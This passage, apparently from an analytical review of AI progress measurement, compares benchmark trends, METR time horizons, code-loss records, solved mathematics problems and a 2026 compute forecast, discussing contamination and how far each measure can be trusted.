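The timing of the acceleration also differed between developers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts that has continued since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores roughly support this. OpenAI's best score rose by about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and by 15 a year from then until GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Anthropic's rose by 11 to 12 points a year between Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 14 a year from then until Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 115 to 133, so OpenAI's early rate could have been much higher or lower.

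Test questions spreading across the web would probably have reached both companies' training data at about the same time, so this kind of contamination is unlikely to have caused an acceleration that began at one company. A more likely cause is something OpenAI adopted first. That could be reasoning training, the explanation nostalgebraist favours, or heavier tuning to benchmarks.

### Time horizons

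METR's time horizon does not depend on an index's estimates of benchmark difficulty. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an update based on models from 2024 and 2025 put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI also found that growth in the horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, a smaller and later acceleration than in its index.

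Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon (R² = 0.85). This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated. The horizon tasks mostly involve software, which developers have also targeted in training. If that training raised scores on both measures more than it improved models' usefulness, both trends would be too steep.

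METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers would have rejected a similar share of older agents' passing repairs, the trend in passing repairs would still be sound, but the finding covers only recent agents.

Individual horizon estimates are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's copy of the METR data, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, that interval covers about a year of progress.

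### Loss on unseen code

Pretraining loss avoids most of the problems of benchmarks. It has no answer format to practise and no pass mark, and it doesn't depend on the length of a model's answers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure for all developers and published OpenAI's record for models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

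Cotra and Denain found a break in OpenAI's record in February 2026, when the yearly fall in loss increased from 0.022 to 0.156. The record shows no acceleration in 2024, when the capability index sped up. The index may still be right, because reasoning training can raise capability without changing this loss, as with GPT-4o and o3.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports a disagreement in the other direction, in which the loss broke from its trend while two capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, did not. METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, a difference the loss does not measure. Their note had received less review than METR's usual reports.

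Loss can also be biased. The test text comes from OpenAI's codebase, and newer models may have trained on more code in a similar style. They would then predict this text better without improving as much on other text, much as soft contamination raises a benchmark score. The published acceleration also comes from only one company and one kind of text. Converting a fall in loss into a yearly efficiency gain requires knowing how much compute each model used and how loss falls with compute when the methods stay the same.

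### Solved problems in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased OpenAI model with the same pretraining solved it. Leaked answers can't explain these results, because no answers existed, so at least some of the recent rise in mathematics scores must reflect real ability.

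A list of solved problems isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and developers don't always publish how many problems a model failed to solve or how much computation it used. Nobody gave the same problems to each earlier generation of models under the same conditions. The number of solutions can also rise because companies try more problems or spend more on each one.

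### The forecast for September 2026

Scher's post included a forecast that could have tested the catch-up estimate. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after training with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The central estimate is about a quarter of the compute used to train the smaller Qwen model discussed earlier.

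Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. That prediction implies a 13-fold fall in compute, so the two forecasts were close despite the dispute over method. Compute estimates are so rough that most plausible outcomes would be consistent with both forecasts.

The forecast's date has passed, but scores on the current index can't show whether it came true. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced some of the index's benchmarks with harder ones, and the leading models' scores dropped from about 73 to about 50. A score of 65 is therefore much harder to reach on the new version than on the one in the forecast. Testing the forecast fairly would require running the December 2025 benchmarks, with the original scoring, on the small models released since then, and estimating the training compute of those that reach 65.

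Even a correct forecast would not show that the progress was real, because the forecast is about the compute needed to reach a score, and a small model with an inflated score would count. Shah said this when making the prediction, and expected real catch-up progress to be slower than the fall in compute it implied.
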